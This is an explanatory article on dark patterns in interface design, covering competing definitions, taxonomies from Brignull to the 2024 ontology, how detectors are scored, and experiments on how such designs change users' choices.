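# Dark patterns: how manipulative interface design is classified and automatically detected

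## What counts as a dark pattern

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, deceives or obstructs users to the benefit of the service that runs it. Shopping sites, social networks, games and cookie notices contain examples. Some designers and researchers now prefer the name "deceptive design pattern".

An online florist's checkout page might use three dark patterns. It might put a greeting card the customer didn't choose in the basket ("sneak into basket"), show a ten-minute discount clock that restarts when the page is reloaded ("countdown timer"), and add a $2.99 "care and handling" fee only after the customer has entered an address and card number ("hidden costs"). Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, found all three on real shopping websites. Avasflowers.net added the card, and proflowers.com charged the $2.99.

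These tricks work in very different ways. The card relies on people leaving their basket unchanged. The clock creates a false belief. The fee is clearly shown, but only after the customer has done the work of ordering and would rather pay than start again elsewhere. A definition has to cover all of these tricks without also covering every advertisement and clumsy form.

### Origin of the term

Designers borrowed the word "pattern" from architecture, where it meant a proven solution to a recurring problem. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) traces the word's path into interface design in the 1990s and the rise soon afterwards of "antipattern", a common solution that works badly. Harry Brignull, a British user experience designer, wrote in *Dark Patterns*, a blog post of 8 July (Brignull, 2010), that antipatterns come from laziness and mistakes. He proposed the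 name "dark patterns" for bad designs crafted with care and "a solid understanding of human psychology", which had no name of their own.

In the post, Brignull asked for help with a conference talk and gave a starter list of examples. Low-cost airlines added insurance to the basket unasked. Mailing lists required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. Supermarkets bundled goods in different sizes so that shoppers could not compare prices, an example which shows that Brignull did not think the problem was confined to screens. He left out outright scams because he considered them clumsy and easy to spot, and wanted tricks used by "above-board products and services". In August he opened darkpatterns.org to name and shame the companies responsible, as he recounted in a later List Apart article, *Dark Patterns*. By late September the technology press was covering the talk, and Engadget's *'Dark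 Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010) told readers that they would recognise most of the examples.

### What the definitions require

Brignull's site described dark patterns as "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people do things they did not mean to do, such as buying something or signing up. This description specifies the means (a trick) and the effect on the user (an unintended act), but not who benefits.

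Mathur and colleagues define dark patterns as design choices that "benefit an online service by coercing, steering, or deceiving users" into unintended and potentially harmful decisions. This definition covers more than deception and does not mention the designer's intent. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, requires a dark pattern to be deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and embedded in the interface itself. The last condition excludes phishing and malware, which attack from outside the product.

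Lawmakers have also addressed intent. In *Avoiding Dark Patterns*, the California Privacy Protection Agency reminded businesses that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on the user's choice. Under the accompanying regulation, *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, a business's intent is "not determinative" but remains a factor. Michael Macko, the agency's deputy director for enforcement, went slightly further than the regulation in a statement on Brignull's present site, Deceptive Patterns, saying that dark patterns "aren't about intent, they're about effect".

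| Definition | Benefit to the service | Means | Effect on the user | Designer's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brignull's site | Absent | Tricks | Acts the user did not mean | Absent from the wording |
| Mathur and colleagues | Required | Coercing, steering or deceiving | Unintended, potentially harmful decisions | Absent |
| *DECEPTICON* | Absent | Deception or manipulation within the interface | A task outcome that the designer wants | Required |
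| California regulation | Absent | Any interface design | Substantially impaired autonomy or choice | A factor, never decisive |

Definitions of dark patterns differ throughout the literature. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compared 19 definitions from research papers, official reports and legislation, and found 13 different ways in which an interface was supposed to act on users. Eight of the definitions involved the designer's intent, and only four involved a benefit to the service. The paper counted California's statute among the eight, presumably because it describes an interface "designed or manipulated" to have a certain effect, but even careful readers can disagree about whether a definition like this includes intent.

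Several definitions also fail to fit their own examples. Brignull's list includes confirmshaming, where the button for declining an offer has a guilt-inducing label. This is rude, but it isn't a trick, because the user can see exactly what is going on. Another team defined dark patterns as "deceptive functionality" but included nagging, which interrupts people repeatedly without telling them anything false. The 2021 comparison concluded that dark patterns are a family of related concerns with no single core, much as legal scholars have argued about privacy. *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition.

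### Persuasion, nudges and bad design

A shop can encourage people to buy without using a dark pattern. Free returns and extra product photographs make people more likely to buy, but Mathur and colleagues say neither is a dark pattern because neither subverts the customer's decision. Philosophers draw a similar line. Persuasion appeals openly to people's capacity to decide, coercion uses force or threats, and manipulation subverts their decision-making. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, which matters for cases like confirmshaming.

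The difference between ordinary persuasion and a dark pattern can be one of degree, as free trials that turn into paid subscriptions show. Brignull compared three of them in his A List Apart article. Apple's MobileMe explained the terms prominently and emailed a reminder seven days before the first charge. A DVD rental company explained the terms just as well but sent no reminder, so some customers forgot and paid. A credit rating service also sent no reminder, and it worded its card form so that anyone who read only the opening would think the card was for checking identity. Apple's trial is ordinary persuasion, and the credit rating service's is a dark pattern. Brignull didn't firmly classify the DVD company's trial, noting that reminders might make it unprofitable, but an automatic detector has to classify such cases.

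Nudges are harder to separate from dark patterns because they often use the same mechanism. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for an intervention that steers people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The standard example is a retirement savings plan that enrols employees by default, so more people save because few bother to opt out. An airline that adds insurance to the basket exploits the same inertia, and its customers are also free to remove it. *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) attributes the difference to deception and unequal information, but a pre-ticked box in full view conceals very little. The pension and the insurance differ mainly in whose interests the default serves, which is a judgement about welfare that can't be made from the screen alone. Thaler and Sunstein later adopted the word "sludge" for friction that wastes people's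 time or keeps them from things they need.

Intent is usually what separates dark patterns from bad design. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) calls intentionality a key difference between dark patterns and antipatterns. Its examples of antipatterns are links that read only "Click here!" and phone layouts stretched across desktop screens, which annoy users and benefit no one. These are easy to classify, but Brignull's example of a mailing list that requires a password to unsubscribe is harder, because a lazy programmer or a cunning marketer could have built the same page. Brignull also conceded that some businesses arrive at dark patterns "by mistake or misadventure" and then grow used to the revenue. An A/B test, which shows different versions to different users and keeps the one that scores best, can even select a trick that nobody planned.

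In these cases, whether the design benefits the service is a better test than intent. A stretched layout drives customers away, while requiring a password to unsubscribe keeps people on the list. An outsider can judge this without reading internal email, though the judgment is still an inference.

### Definitions that a program can apply

Most of the definitions above depend on what the designer intended ("intentional") or what the user intended ("things you didn't mean to do"). A detector, meaning any program that labels an interface as containing a given dark pattern, can't observe either intention. It has access only to text, pixels, page code and perhaps a record of what happened after each click. It therefore needs an operational definition, one that two observers or a program could apply to the interface alone and get the same answer.

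For the florist's page such definitions are not hard to write:

- The basket contains an item that no recorded click added.
- The clock shows more time after a reload than before it.
- The final total exceeds the basket total by a charge that no earlier page mentioned.

Each of these tests is narrower than the idea behind it. A shop could show a false deadline on a countdown that doesn't reset when the page reloads, and it would go undetected. The tests also describe only the page, so accusing the company of deliberate manipulation would require other evidence. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), a paper on automatic detection, illustrates its "urgency" category with a real shop's page but adds in a footnote that the site's administrator may not have intended a dark pattern.

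European law has also moved away from intent, though not yet to a test that a program could run. *Recital 67* of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect". The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend a ban to every trader with an online interface. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Applying that test would still require an experiment or a judgement about how people would respond. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal's annex as a list of dark patterns banned in all circumstances. Such a list suits a detector much better,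 because the detector would only have to recognise the listed designs. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers compare its output with the ground truth, which is a set of labels that people have assigned by hand. For dark patterns, these labels are agreed opinions, so researchers first check how well the labelers agree.

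Suppose two annotators look at the same 100 checkout pages and mark each one as having a false countdown or not. Both mark 15 pages "yes" and both mark 75 "no". They split over the other 10, five in each direction. That is 90% agreement, but some of it would have come about by luck. Each annotator says "yes" to 20 pages in 100, so two people answering at random at that rate would both say "yes" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "no" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

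kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Kappa measures how closely two annotators agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two members of Mathur's team separately examined 200 groups of similar text snippets from shopping sites and reached a kappa of 0.74. They then discussed their disagreements, and one researcher labelled the remaining groups, which numbered more than 1,500. This is a common way to save time, but it means that most of the labels rest on one person's judgment. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two annotators who overlook the same hidden fee still count as agreeing.

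Say the two annotators talk through their 10 disputed pages and decide that five of them do have a false countdown. The ground truth is now 20 pages with one and 80 without. A detector runs on all 100:

| | False countdown | No false countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 12 | 4 |
| Detector stays silent | 8 | 76 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. A regulator about to send warning letters cares most about precision. Someone who wants to know how common a practice is also needs recall, or at least an estimate of it.

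F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 for these counts. It stays close to the lower of the two figures. A detector with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the cases has an F1 of 0.18, while the plain average of its precision and recall is 0.55.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all pages it labels correctly, is 88% here. This is misleadingly high, since a program that never raised an alarm would score 80%. Mathur and colleagues had the same problem while compiling a list of shopping sites, before they looked for dark patterns. They tested a commercial website classifier on 500 sites they had labelled by hand, 57 of which were shops. It was 89% accurate but missed 93% of the shops. Labelling every site "not a shop" would have been almost exactly as accurate. They used a different service, which missed 18% of the shops.

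Precision also depends on how common the pattern is. In the crawl that followed, the team recorded countdown timers on 361 of about 11,000 shopping sites, roughly 3%, and not all of those were false. The invented detector raises a false alarm on 5% of clean pages. If it checks 1,000 pages, 20 of which have a false countdown, it still finds 12 of the 20, but it also flags 49 of the 980 clean pages, and its precision falls from 75% to about 20%.

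## How dark patterns have been classified since 2010

The labels in a ground truth come from a taxonomy, an ordered list that defines each kind of dark pattern. Researchers and regulators have published well over a dozen taxonomies since 2010, and *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counted 69 types in eight academic works. Two teams using different taxonomies can label the same checkout page differently.

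### Lists built from examples

Brignull built his list from tricks he had noticed and tricks other people reported. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (Lewis and Vassileva, 2024) points out that he documented no method. The list reached 12 types in 2018, when he added confirmshaming, and it had no categories. Its strength was its names, such as "roach motel" for a situation that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like a premium subscription. The European Commission and the OECD have both adopted that term.

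Conti and Sobiesk published a taxonomy in *Malicious interface design* (2010), about ten weeks before Brignull's first post. They used the term "malicious interface", rather than "dark pattern", for an interface that a designer deliberately builds to work against the user's goals. According to Lewis and Vassileva, 22 undergraduates spent a year gathering examples, and about 75 people at a hacker conference contributed more. The resulting taxonomy had 11 categories. *Evaluating Adversarial Interfaces*, by Tate, Conti and colleagues, lists them all, including trickery, coercion, forced work and obfuscation (hiding things that users want to find).

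These categories are much broader than Brignull's. "Obfuscation" could cover a fee disclosed late, tiny print or a buried privacy setting, on any kind of device. "Sneak into basket" covers one trick on one kind of website, which makes it easy to recognise but useless for studying a game. Later authors often dealt with this by writing a new list for each field. In 2013, José Zagal and colleagues described seven dark patterns in games, including "grinding", which makes players repeat tedious tasks. In 2014, Saul Greenberg and colleagues described eight for systems that sense where people are standing, such as a screen designed to catch the attention of anyone who walks past.

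In 2016, Christoph Bösch and colleagues took established design patterns for protecting privacy, worked out the opposite of each, and compared the results with Brignull's list. For instance, they turned the principle of collecting as little data as possible into the dark strategy "maximize". This method can identify a trick before anyone has complained about it, but only where there is a privacy principle to invert. It produced eight strategies and seven patterns. Later authors ignored the strategies but kept several of the patterns, including "bad defaults" and "immortal accounts", which users can't delete.

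Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, went back to examples and analysed 118 that design practitioners had identified as dark patterns. They first sorted the examples into Brignull's types. Then they set those types aside and grouped the examples afresh by comparing them with one another. This left five strategies:

- Nagging interrupts the user again and again.
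- Obstruction makes a process harder than it needs to be.
- Sneaking conceals relevant information.
- Interface interference makes some options more prominent than others.
- Forced action requires the user to do something in order to continue.

These categories describe what the designer is trying to do, so they apply equally well to a shop, a game or a cookie notice. They have lasted better than any others. The European Commission's list includes all five, and Brignull added most of them to his site in 2023, when he expanded its list to 16 types. That list still has no hierarchy, so "obstruction" sits beside "hard to cancel", which is a form of it.

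All the lists that began with examples may omit the most effective tricks, because people submit only the tricks they notice.

### Classifying by attribute

Mathur and colleagues crawled shopping websites for examples of dark patterns and sorted them into 15 types in seven categories. They also classified each type by attributes that many kinds of dark pattern share, answering five questions about each type with "always", "sometimes" or "never".

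| Attribute | Defining question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Does the design put unequal weights or burdens on the choices it offers? | A large "accept" button for cookies, with the opt-out on another page |
| Covert | Is the effect of the design hidden from users? | A decoy product whose only purpose is to make another look like good value |
| Deceptive | Does the design create false beliefs, by misstatement, misleading statement or omission? | A "limited-time" discount that starts again when the page reloads |
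| Hides information | Does the design obscure or delay information that users need? | Extra charges that appear at the end of checkout |
| Restrictive | Does the design restrict the choices available? | Registration that is possible only with a social media account |

Each trick has one place in a list of types, but it can have any combination of attributes. The florist's unrequested greeting card is deceptive and hides information, but Mathur and colleagues say it isn't covert, because the customer can see it in the basket. A countdown timer can be covert and deceptive. Confirmshaming is only asymmetric. The card and the timer are different types, but a consumer protection lawyer may be able to use the same law against both because they are deceptive.

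Researchers can also use attributes to describe a new trick without first naming it, and can turn them into survey questions. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025) used attributes to measure how well participants spotted dark patterns.

Broad attributes such as asymmetry are harder for a program to use than specific patterns. Software can check whether a basket contains an extra item, but whether an effect is hidden from users depends on what users realise. Small differences in the wording of a definition also change how a design is classified. In a footnote, Mathur and colleagues limit asymmetry to explicit choices in the interface. A subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel therefore counts as restrictive and information-hiding in their scheme, but not as asymmetric, although most people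 would probably call it a perfect example of asymmetry.

The five attributes didn't cover every known pattern either. Some games let players pay to skip difficult levels, which puts players with less money at a disadvantage. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* added a sixth attribute, "disparate treatment", for designs that treat one group of users worse than another.

### The 2024 ontology

By 2022 regulators were also writing lists, often with new names for existing patterns. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, had a category called "skipping" that was nearly the same as "sneaking". Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) aimed to merge the lists in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. An ontology is a shared vocabulary that also records how its terms relate to one another.

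The team started with ten taxonomies. Five were Brignull's list and the academic taxonomies by Bösch, Gray and colleagues (2018), Mathur, and the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. The other five came from the European Data Protection Board, the European Commission, the OECD, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Together, the ten taxonomies had 245 entries, or 262 after the team included later revisions.

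The team traced each entry to its earliest source, guessing the source where a regulator had cited none. They then put the entries on a digital whiteboard and grouped those with matching definitions. Many were too specific to be strategies and too general to describe anything on a screen, so the team added a middle level. They left out 12 of the original entries: Bösch's eight strategies, which no later work had used, and four from the British regulator that described ordinary features of digital systems, such as feedback.

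The ontology's top level has five strategies. Sneaking, obstruction, interface interference and forced action remain from 2018. Nagging moves down to the middle level, as a kind of forced action. The fifth strategy is social engineering, which exploits people's cognitive biases and their wish to follow social norms. It groups the tricks based on urgency, scarcity and other shoppers' behaviour that Mathur and colleagues had made prominent.

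The total is 64 types in the paper's abstract but 65 in its main text, which has five high-level, 25 middle-level and 35 low-level patterns. The paper's ontology diagrams contain only 34 low-level patterns, which supports the total of 64.

The florist's $2.99 handling fee can be classified at three levels. The highest is sneaking, which means hiding, disguising or delaying important information. The middle level is "hiding information", where customers expect to have all the relevant facts when they make a choice, but get some of them later or not at all. The lowest is "drip pricing, hidden costs, or partitioned pricing", where the full price appears only after the customer has put effort into the purchase. The definition of sneaking is broad enough that it would fit a voice assistant or a headset as well as a website. A program could look for the lowest-level pattern by comparing prices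 at different stages of checkout.

Gray and colleagues argue that detectors should concentrate on the lowest level, because existing attempts at detection show that patterns at the higher levels require too much interpretation to find at scale. They wrote the low-level definitions to a fixed template that specifies what changes in the interface, what the user wrongly expects, and what happens as a result.

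The ontology can also incorporate new research without adding an entry each time. A study of Japanese apps proposed "untranslation", where part or all of an app is in a language its users don't know. The ontology already had "wrong language", so the team widened that entry. Another study described services that begin deleting an account only after a waiting period, which the team added as a new low-level pattern under "roach motel".

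The definitions have had only light testing. The team posted 30 of them to an online community of more than 100 researchers, lawyers and regulators, and a little over ten people gave feedback, nearly all of it positive. This suggests that experts find the definitions sensible, but it doesn't show that two annotators would apply them in the same way. The team left formal evaluation to later work. The paper also has at least one inconsistency, since confirmshaming is under "shaming" in the diagram but under "personalization" in the list of definitions.

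### One message under three schemes

Several recent taxonomies include messages such as "Only 2 left in stock" on a shop's product page, but classify them differently.

| Scheme | Category | Also in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Scarcity | High-demand messages |
| European Commission | Urgency | Countdown timers, limited-time messages |
| 2024 ontology | Social proof, within social engineering | Testimonials, celebrity endorsements |

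Each choice reflects a different theory of why the message works. People may want the product because it is rare, because they have to hurry, or because others have evidently been buying it. All three reasons could apply to the same customer. The ontology's choice is the oddest, because it has a separate category for "scarcity and popularity claims" that it uses for messages about high demand.

Mathur and colleagues recorded 481 instances of urgency (393 countdown timers and 88 limited-time messages) and 632 low-stock messages. Counting the low-stock messages as urgency, as the Commission's list does, would raise the urgency count to 1,113 for the same websites. Figures for a whole category are therefore hard to compare between studies, but comparing figures for low-stock messages is much safer.

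The schemes also differ on whether a true message can be a dark pattern. Mathur and colleagues define a low-stock message as one indicating that quantities are limited, whether or not this is true. The ontology requires the claim to be misleading or false, as does the FTC, which lists a "False Low Stock Message". A shop that correctly says it has two items left is using a dark pattern under the first definition but not under the others.

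A detector's score can depend on whether every low-stock message counts as a dark pattern or only the false ones. Suppose 100 shops display such a message, and it is false at 30 of them. A program that flags all 100 messages and nothing else has a precision of 1 under the first definition and 0.3 under the second.

### Do the lists share a concept?

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* argues that disagreements like these are about more than labels, because the lists share no single concept. The paper did find two themes throughout the literature. Dark patterns either change the choices people have or control the information they receive. But any definition specific enough to act on would exclude much of what researchers have catalogued.

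The themes and attributes also don't explain what is wrong with a design. For example, most shops make the "buy" button bigger than the link to the returns policy, an asymmetry few people object to. The paper concludes that researchers should state their normative grounds for objecting to a design, and it proposes four.

Its worked example is a form from the gym chain Virgin Active. To refuse marketing, a customer had to untick the first box and leave the second one ticked. Different objections to this form require different evidence.

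An objection based on individual welfare is that the form leaves customers worse off because they lose money or privacy, or spend extra effort. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people either the original form or a plainly worded one and comparing how closely each group's choices matched what they wanted. A fair standard of comparison is difficult to find because people's preferences are unstable and hard to measure, and all marketing tries to shape them.

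Collective welfare covers harm to competition, clear pricing and trust in the market. Researchers could ask people how far they trust online services before and after they use each design. Researchers who apply this standard can object to a design that its users don't mind, such as a game that rewards players for inviting all their friends. They also need some way to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. In *The collective welfare dimension of dark patterns regulation*, Di Porto and Egberts (2024) later applied this standard and argued that existing laws can't deal with such harms.

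A third objection is that the form defeats the purpose of a particular rule. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be informed and unambiguous, and researchers could test this by showing people a screenshot and asking what each box does. This objection is usually the easiest to turn into a measurement. However, its moral force comes from the law, so it is of little use where the law is mistaken or doesn't address the practice.

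The last ground is autonomy, people's right to act on their own reasons. The relevant evidence might be whether customers notice that they have a choice. Autonomy applies to nearly all the patterns in the literature, but it is hard to say where acceptable persuasion stops. It can also count against designs that improve people's welfare, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, because they rely on inertia.

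### The case for a common vocabulary

Gray and colleagues accept that the field lacks a shared language, but they think there is already broad agreement about the main components of dark patterns. They argue for the ontology largely on practical grounds. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that pre-selected consent violates the GDPR. If regulators everywhere filed such rulings under "bad defaults", an official in another country could find this one and build on it. In one sign of convergence, the European Data Protection Board renamed its category "hindering" to "obstructing" in 2023, which brought it closer to the academic lists.

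Lewis and Vassileva compare classifying dark patterns to the international system for labelling hazardous chemicals. Their comparison answers part of the 2021 critique well. Flammable and poisonous chemicals do harm in unrelated ways, but it is still useful for every country to label them with the same symbols. A shared vocabulary for dark patterns could be useful in the same way, even if the patterns share no defining feature.

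Their own attempt to merge the lists is less persuasive. They drew the patterns as a network, linking each pattern to the ones it uses, and ran clustering software on it. They found ten clusters, and "information hiding" had the most incoming links, with 27. But the number of clusters often changed between runs, so they ran the software five times and kept the most common result. They also used their own judgement to merge similar patterns between rounds. The clusters are a reasonable way to organise the literature, but weak evidence that dark patterns naturally fall into ten groups.

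A shared vocabulary also leaves the normative question open. The ontology's template for high-level patterns requires each strategy to limit users' "autonomy, decision-making, or free choice". This relies on the autonomy ground, which has the same problem of where to stop. Read literally, the low-level pattern "bundling" could include a supermarket's lunch deal, because it covers grouping products into a package at a special price so that customers may not know what each would cost separately.

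Other authors have tried to supply the missing concept. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a two-part test in which the design must depart from how such a feature normally works, and the departure must benefit the service's owner at the user's expense. The florist's greeting card clearly counts as a dark pattern under this test, since people expect a basket to contain only what they put in it. The test is harder to apply to a new kind of product, because nobody yet knows what is normal for it. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* identifies the core problem as wrongful self-dealing, in which a company uses its control of the design to benefit itself at a vulnerable party's expense. Both proposals make the service's benefit central, unlike most of the definitions in the 2021 comparison.

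*All in one stroke?* (2021) suggests instead asking users which combinations of attributes they consider unrecognisable, irresistible or unacceptable, so that researchers can learn what is legitimate "without taking a normative stance". Such surveys would be informative, but letting users' opinions decide what is legitimate is itself a normative stance. Surveys are also unreliable for covert designs, because users can't object to an influence they haven't noticed.

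## Experiments on whether dark patterns change people's choices

A taxonomy describes what a design looks like but doesn't measure its effect on people. A florist's countdown clock could fit every definition of false urgency without selling any more bouquets. The effect also matters in law, because California's definition depends on a design's "substantial effect" on choice. Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation on the California privacy regulator's website, that the use of these designs by many companies suggests they work but doesn't prove it.

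The best way to test whether dark patterns change people's choices is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a neutral design or a dark pattern, so any difference in their choices larger than chance would produce comes from the design. Companies do the same in A/B tests, and Strahilevitz described academics as trying to catch up with them.

### Signing up for an identity-theft service

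In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran two experiments on large samples of American adults that matched the census on age, race, gender, region and education. In the first, participants answered questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. The researchers then pretended to calculate a score and told all participants that they were especially concerned about privacy and had been signed up for a data protection plan. After a free trial, they would pay a monthly fee unless they cancelled.

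The control group could simply accept or decline the plan. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, a choice between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" then had to state that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added as many as three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second timer. On its last screen, "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

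| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Quit the survey | Not applicable | 1.5% | 11.1% |

The mild design more than doubled acceptance and annoyed almost nobody. The aggressive design got more sign-ups but drove away one participant in nine. Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns more insidious because companies that use them risk little backlash.

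Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment combined several tricks, so it can't show which of them worked. Their second, with 3,777 participants, varied the wording of the offer and the layout of the buttons separately. Hidden information (the price in small grey print at the bottom of the page), obstruction and trick questions were the most effective. Confirmshaming and claims about other people's choices worked moderately well. Telling people to act fast because only three trials were left did not increase acceptance.

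The trick question provides the clearest evidence of error, because the mistake can be seen without guessing at people's preferences. After making their choice, half the participants had to answer "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Of these, 33.4% said yes, which meant accepting the plan. Only half of those who said yes later reported that they had accepted it, and the rest had agreed without realising.

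The price made little difference. Acceptance was 19.8% when the plan cost $8.99 a month and 17.3% when it cost $38.99, a gap that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Strahilevitz concluded that the effects of dark patterns are much larger than those of price. But the first month was free, and 73.7% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it, so many may have expected never to pay the monthly price.

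### Cookie notices on live websites

Consent banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept or refuse cookies, are easier to study in normal use. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested them on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. The site rotated the banner versions, which should make the groups about as comparable as random assignment would. Most visitors had come from a search engine and stayed less than ten seconds.

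Pre-ticked boxes had by far the largest effect. When a banner listed kinds of cookie, or the companies that set them, with every box already ticked, about 30% of visitors on phones and tablets and 10% of those on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes started empty. Colour had a smaller effect. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", highlighting the button raised clicks from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on computers.

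These percentages include the many visitors who ignored the banner. Among people who submitted a choice on the banner that listed kinds of cookie, 83.6% accepted everything when the boxes were pre-ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Acceptance with pre-ticked boxes can therefore be fairly reported as either 30% or 84%, so anyone comparing studies needs to know whether each figure counts visitors who ignored the banner. Cookiebot, which supplies banners to websites, gave the team records of about three million choices on 2,000 sites, where the equivalent figures were 98.8% and 5.6%. The gap is similar, but this comparison isn't an experiment because the sites had chosen their own settings.

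Pre-ticking probably didn't change anyone's mind about tracking. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them. Someone who just wants the banner gone will press "Submit", and the default determines whether that click counts as consent. But only 110 people answered the survey, so most visitors' reasons are unknown.

Saying that the site "collects your data" instead of "uses cookies" had only a small effect, and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on whether people responded.

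*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a much smaller field experiment, in which a browser extension showed 40 volunteers different consent banners as they visited websites. Removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, while offering detailed choices there lowered it. Showing the notice as a strip along the edge of the page rather than a barrier in front of it made no difference. Because the sample was small and unrepresentative, the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their exact size.

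### Which patterns work, and on whom

A newer study, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of dark pattern. The researchers built a browser extension that inserts dark patterns into 55 real websites, most of them belonging to shops, restaurants and travel companies. They asked 29 people to complete ordinary tasks on these sites, such as adding a particular jacket to the basket, and didn't mention dark patterns until afterwards. 25 of the 29 participants believed the designs came from the websites themselves.

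Participants avoided the dark pattern in 67.5% of cases overall, but the rate varied widely by type. They never chose an unwanted option just because it was more prominent, and they avoided fake social proof 91% of the time and confirmshaming 85%. They avoided trick wording only 47% of the time, preselected options 44%, and hidden information 18%. Some said they closed pop-ups by reflex without reading them, which works well against guilt-inducing messages but badly against pre-ticked boxes.

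*SusBench* had no version of the tasks without dark patterns, so these rates don't measure how much the patterns changed people's choices. The figure for hidden information is especially hard to interpret because it counts anyone who never clicked a line of text to reveal an extra fee, including people who saw the line and didn't care.

Prominent buttons failed completely in *SusBench* but worked on the German shopping site, probably because the two groups wanted different things. *SusBench* participants had a task to finish, and the prominent button usually offered something irrelevant to it. The German site's visitors mostly wanted to get rid of a banner, which any button would do.

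The evidence on urgency is also mixed. Luguri and Strahilevitz found no effect, but a 2023 experiment by Koh and Seah, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that deceptive countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases. A deadline may influence people who are already shopping more than people who have just received an unsolicited offer.

Obstruction worked well in the identity-theft experiment, but on the German site people refused cookies about as often when refusing took five or six extra clicks as when it took a single button. People who are determined to refuse will apparently tolerate some extra clicking, but ten-second timers and repeated pages of warnings are much harder to tolerate.

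The evidence is strongest for designs that rely on people not noticing something or leaving a default alone, and weaker for designs that openly pressure people. Experiments have largely not covered some common patterns, including nagging, infinite scroll and autoplay, because these take up people's attention without producing a specific click that researchers can count.

Luguri and Strahilevitz expected people with less education to be more vulnerable, and the second experiment supports this in a particular sense:

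| Education | Accepted without dark patterns | Accepted with dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No education beyond high school | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| Two-year degree, or college without a degree | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Four-year degree or higher | 17.8% | 22.0% |

Dark patterns more than doubled acceptance in the least educated group and raised it by about a quarter among graduates. The least educated group still accepted the plan least often, but its members were the most reluctant to begin with, so their acceptance rate had more room to rise. In the first experiment, after controlling for income and other characteristics, the link with education held for the mild design but not for the aggressive one. Koh and Seah found that urgency cues had a greater effect on older consumers. The *SusBench* participants were all between 18 and 37, and most were well educated, so their results may understate how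 well these designs work on the general public.

### Regret, harm and real money

None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure lasting harm. Participants in the identity-theft study believed that their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns: Can Consumers Break Out?* Nobody could notice a charge on a bank statement and cancel, or overlook it for a year. Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer people would have cancelled than said they would. If so, the cost per sign-up would be high, but the experiment did not measure it.

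Acceptance rates also don't measure regret. Eleven per cent of the control group took the plan without any pressure, and some of the extra people who accepted under pressure might have been content with it. To measure regret, researchers would have to ask participants again after the first bill, preferably while offering a refund.

The cookie experiments involved real choices, because the German site set or blocked cookies as its visitors instructed, but the stakes for each person were small and mostly invisible. Ethics limits what experimenters can do to volunteers, so these studies don't reproduce what happens to a customer who pays for an unwanted subscription. Several *SusBench* participants also said they had become better at spotting tricks over the years, and a single session can't show how much of a dark pattern's effect remains after repeated exposure.

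### AI agents facing dark patterns

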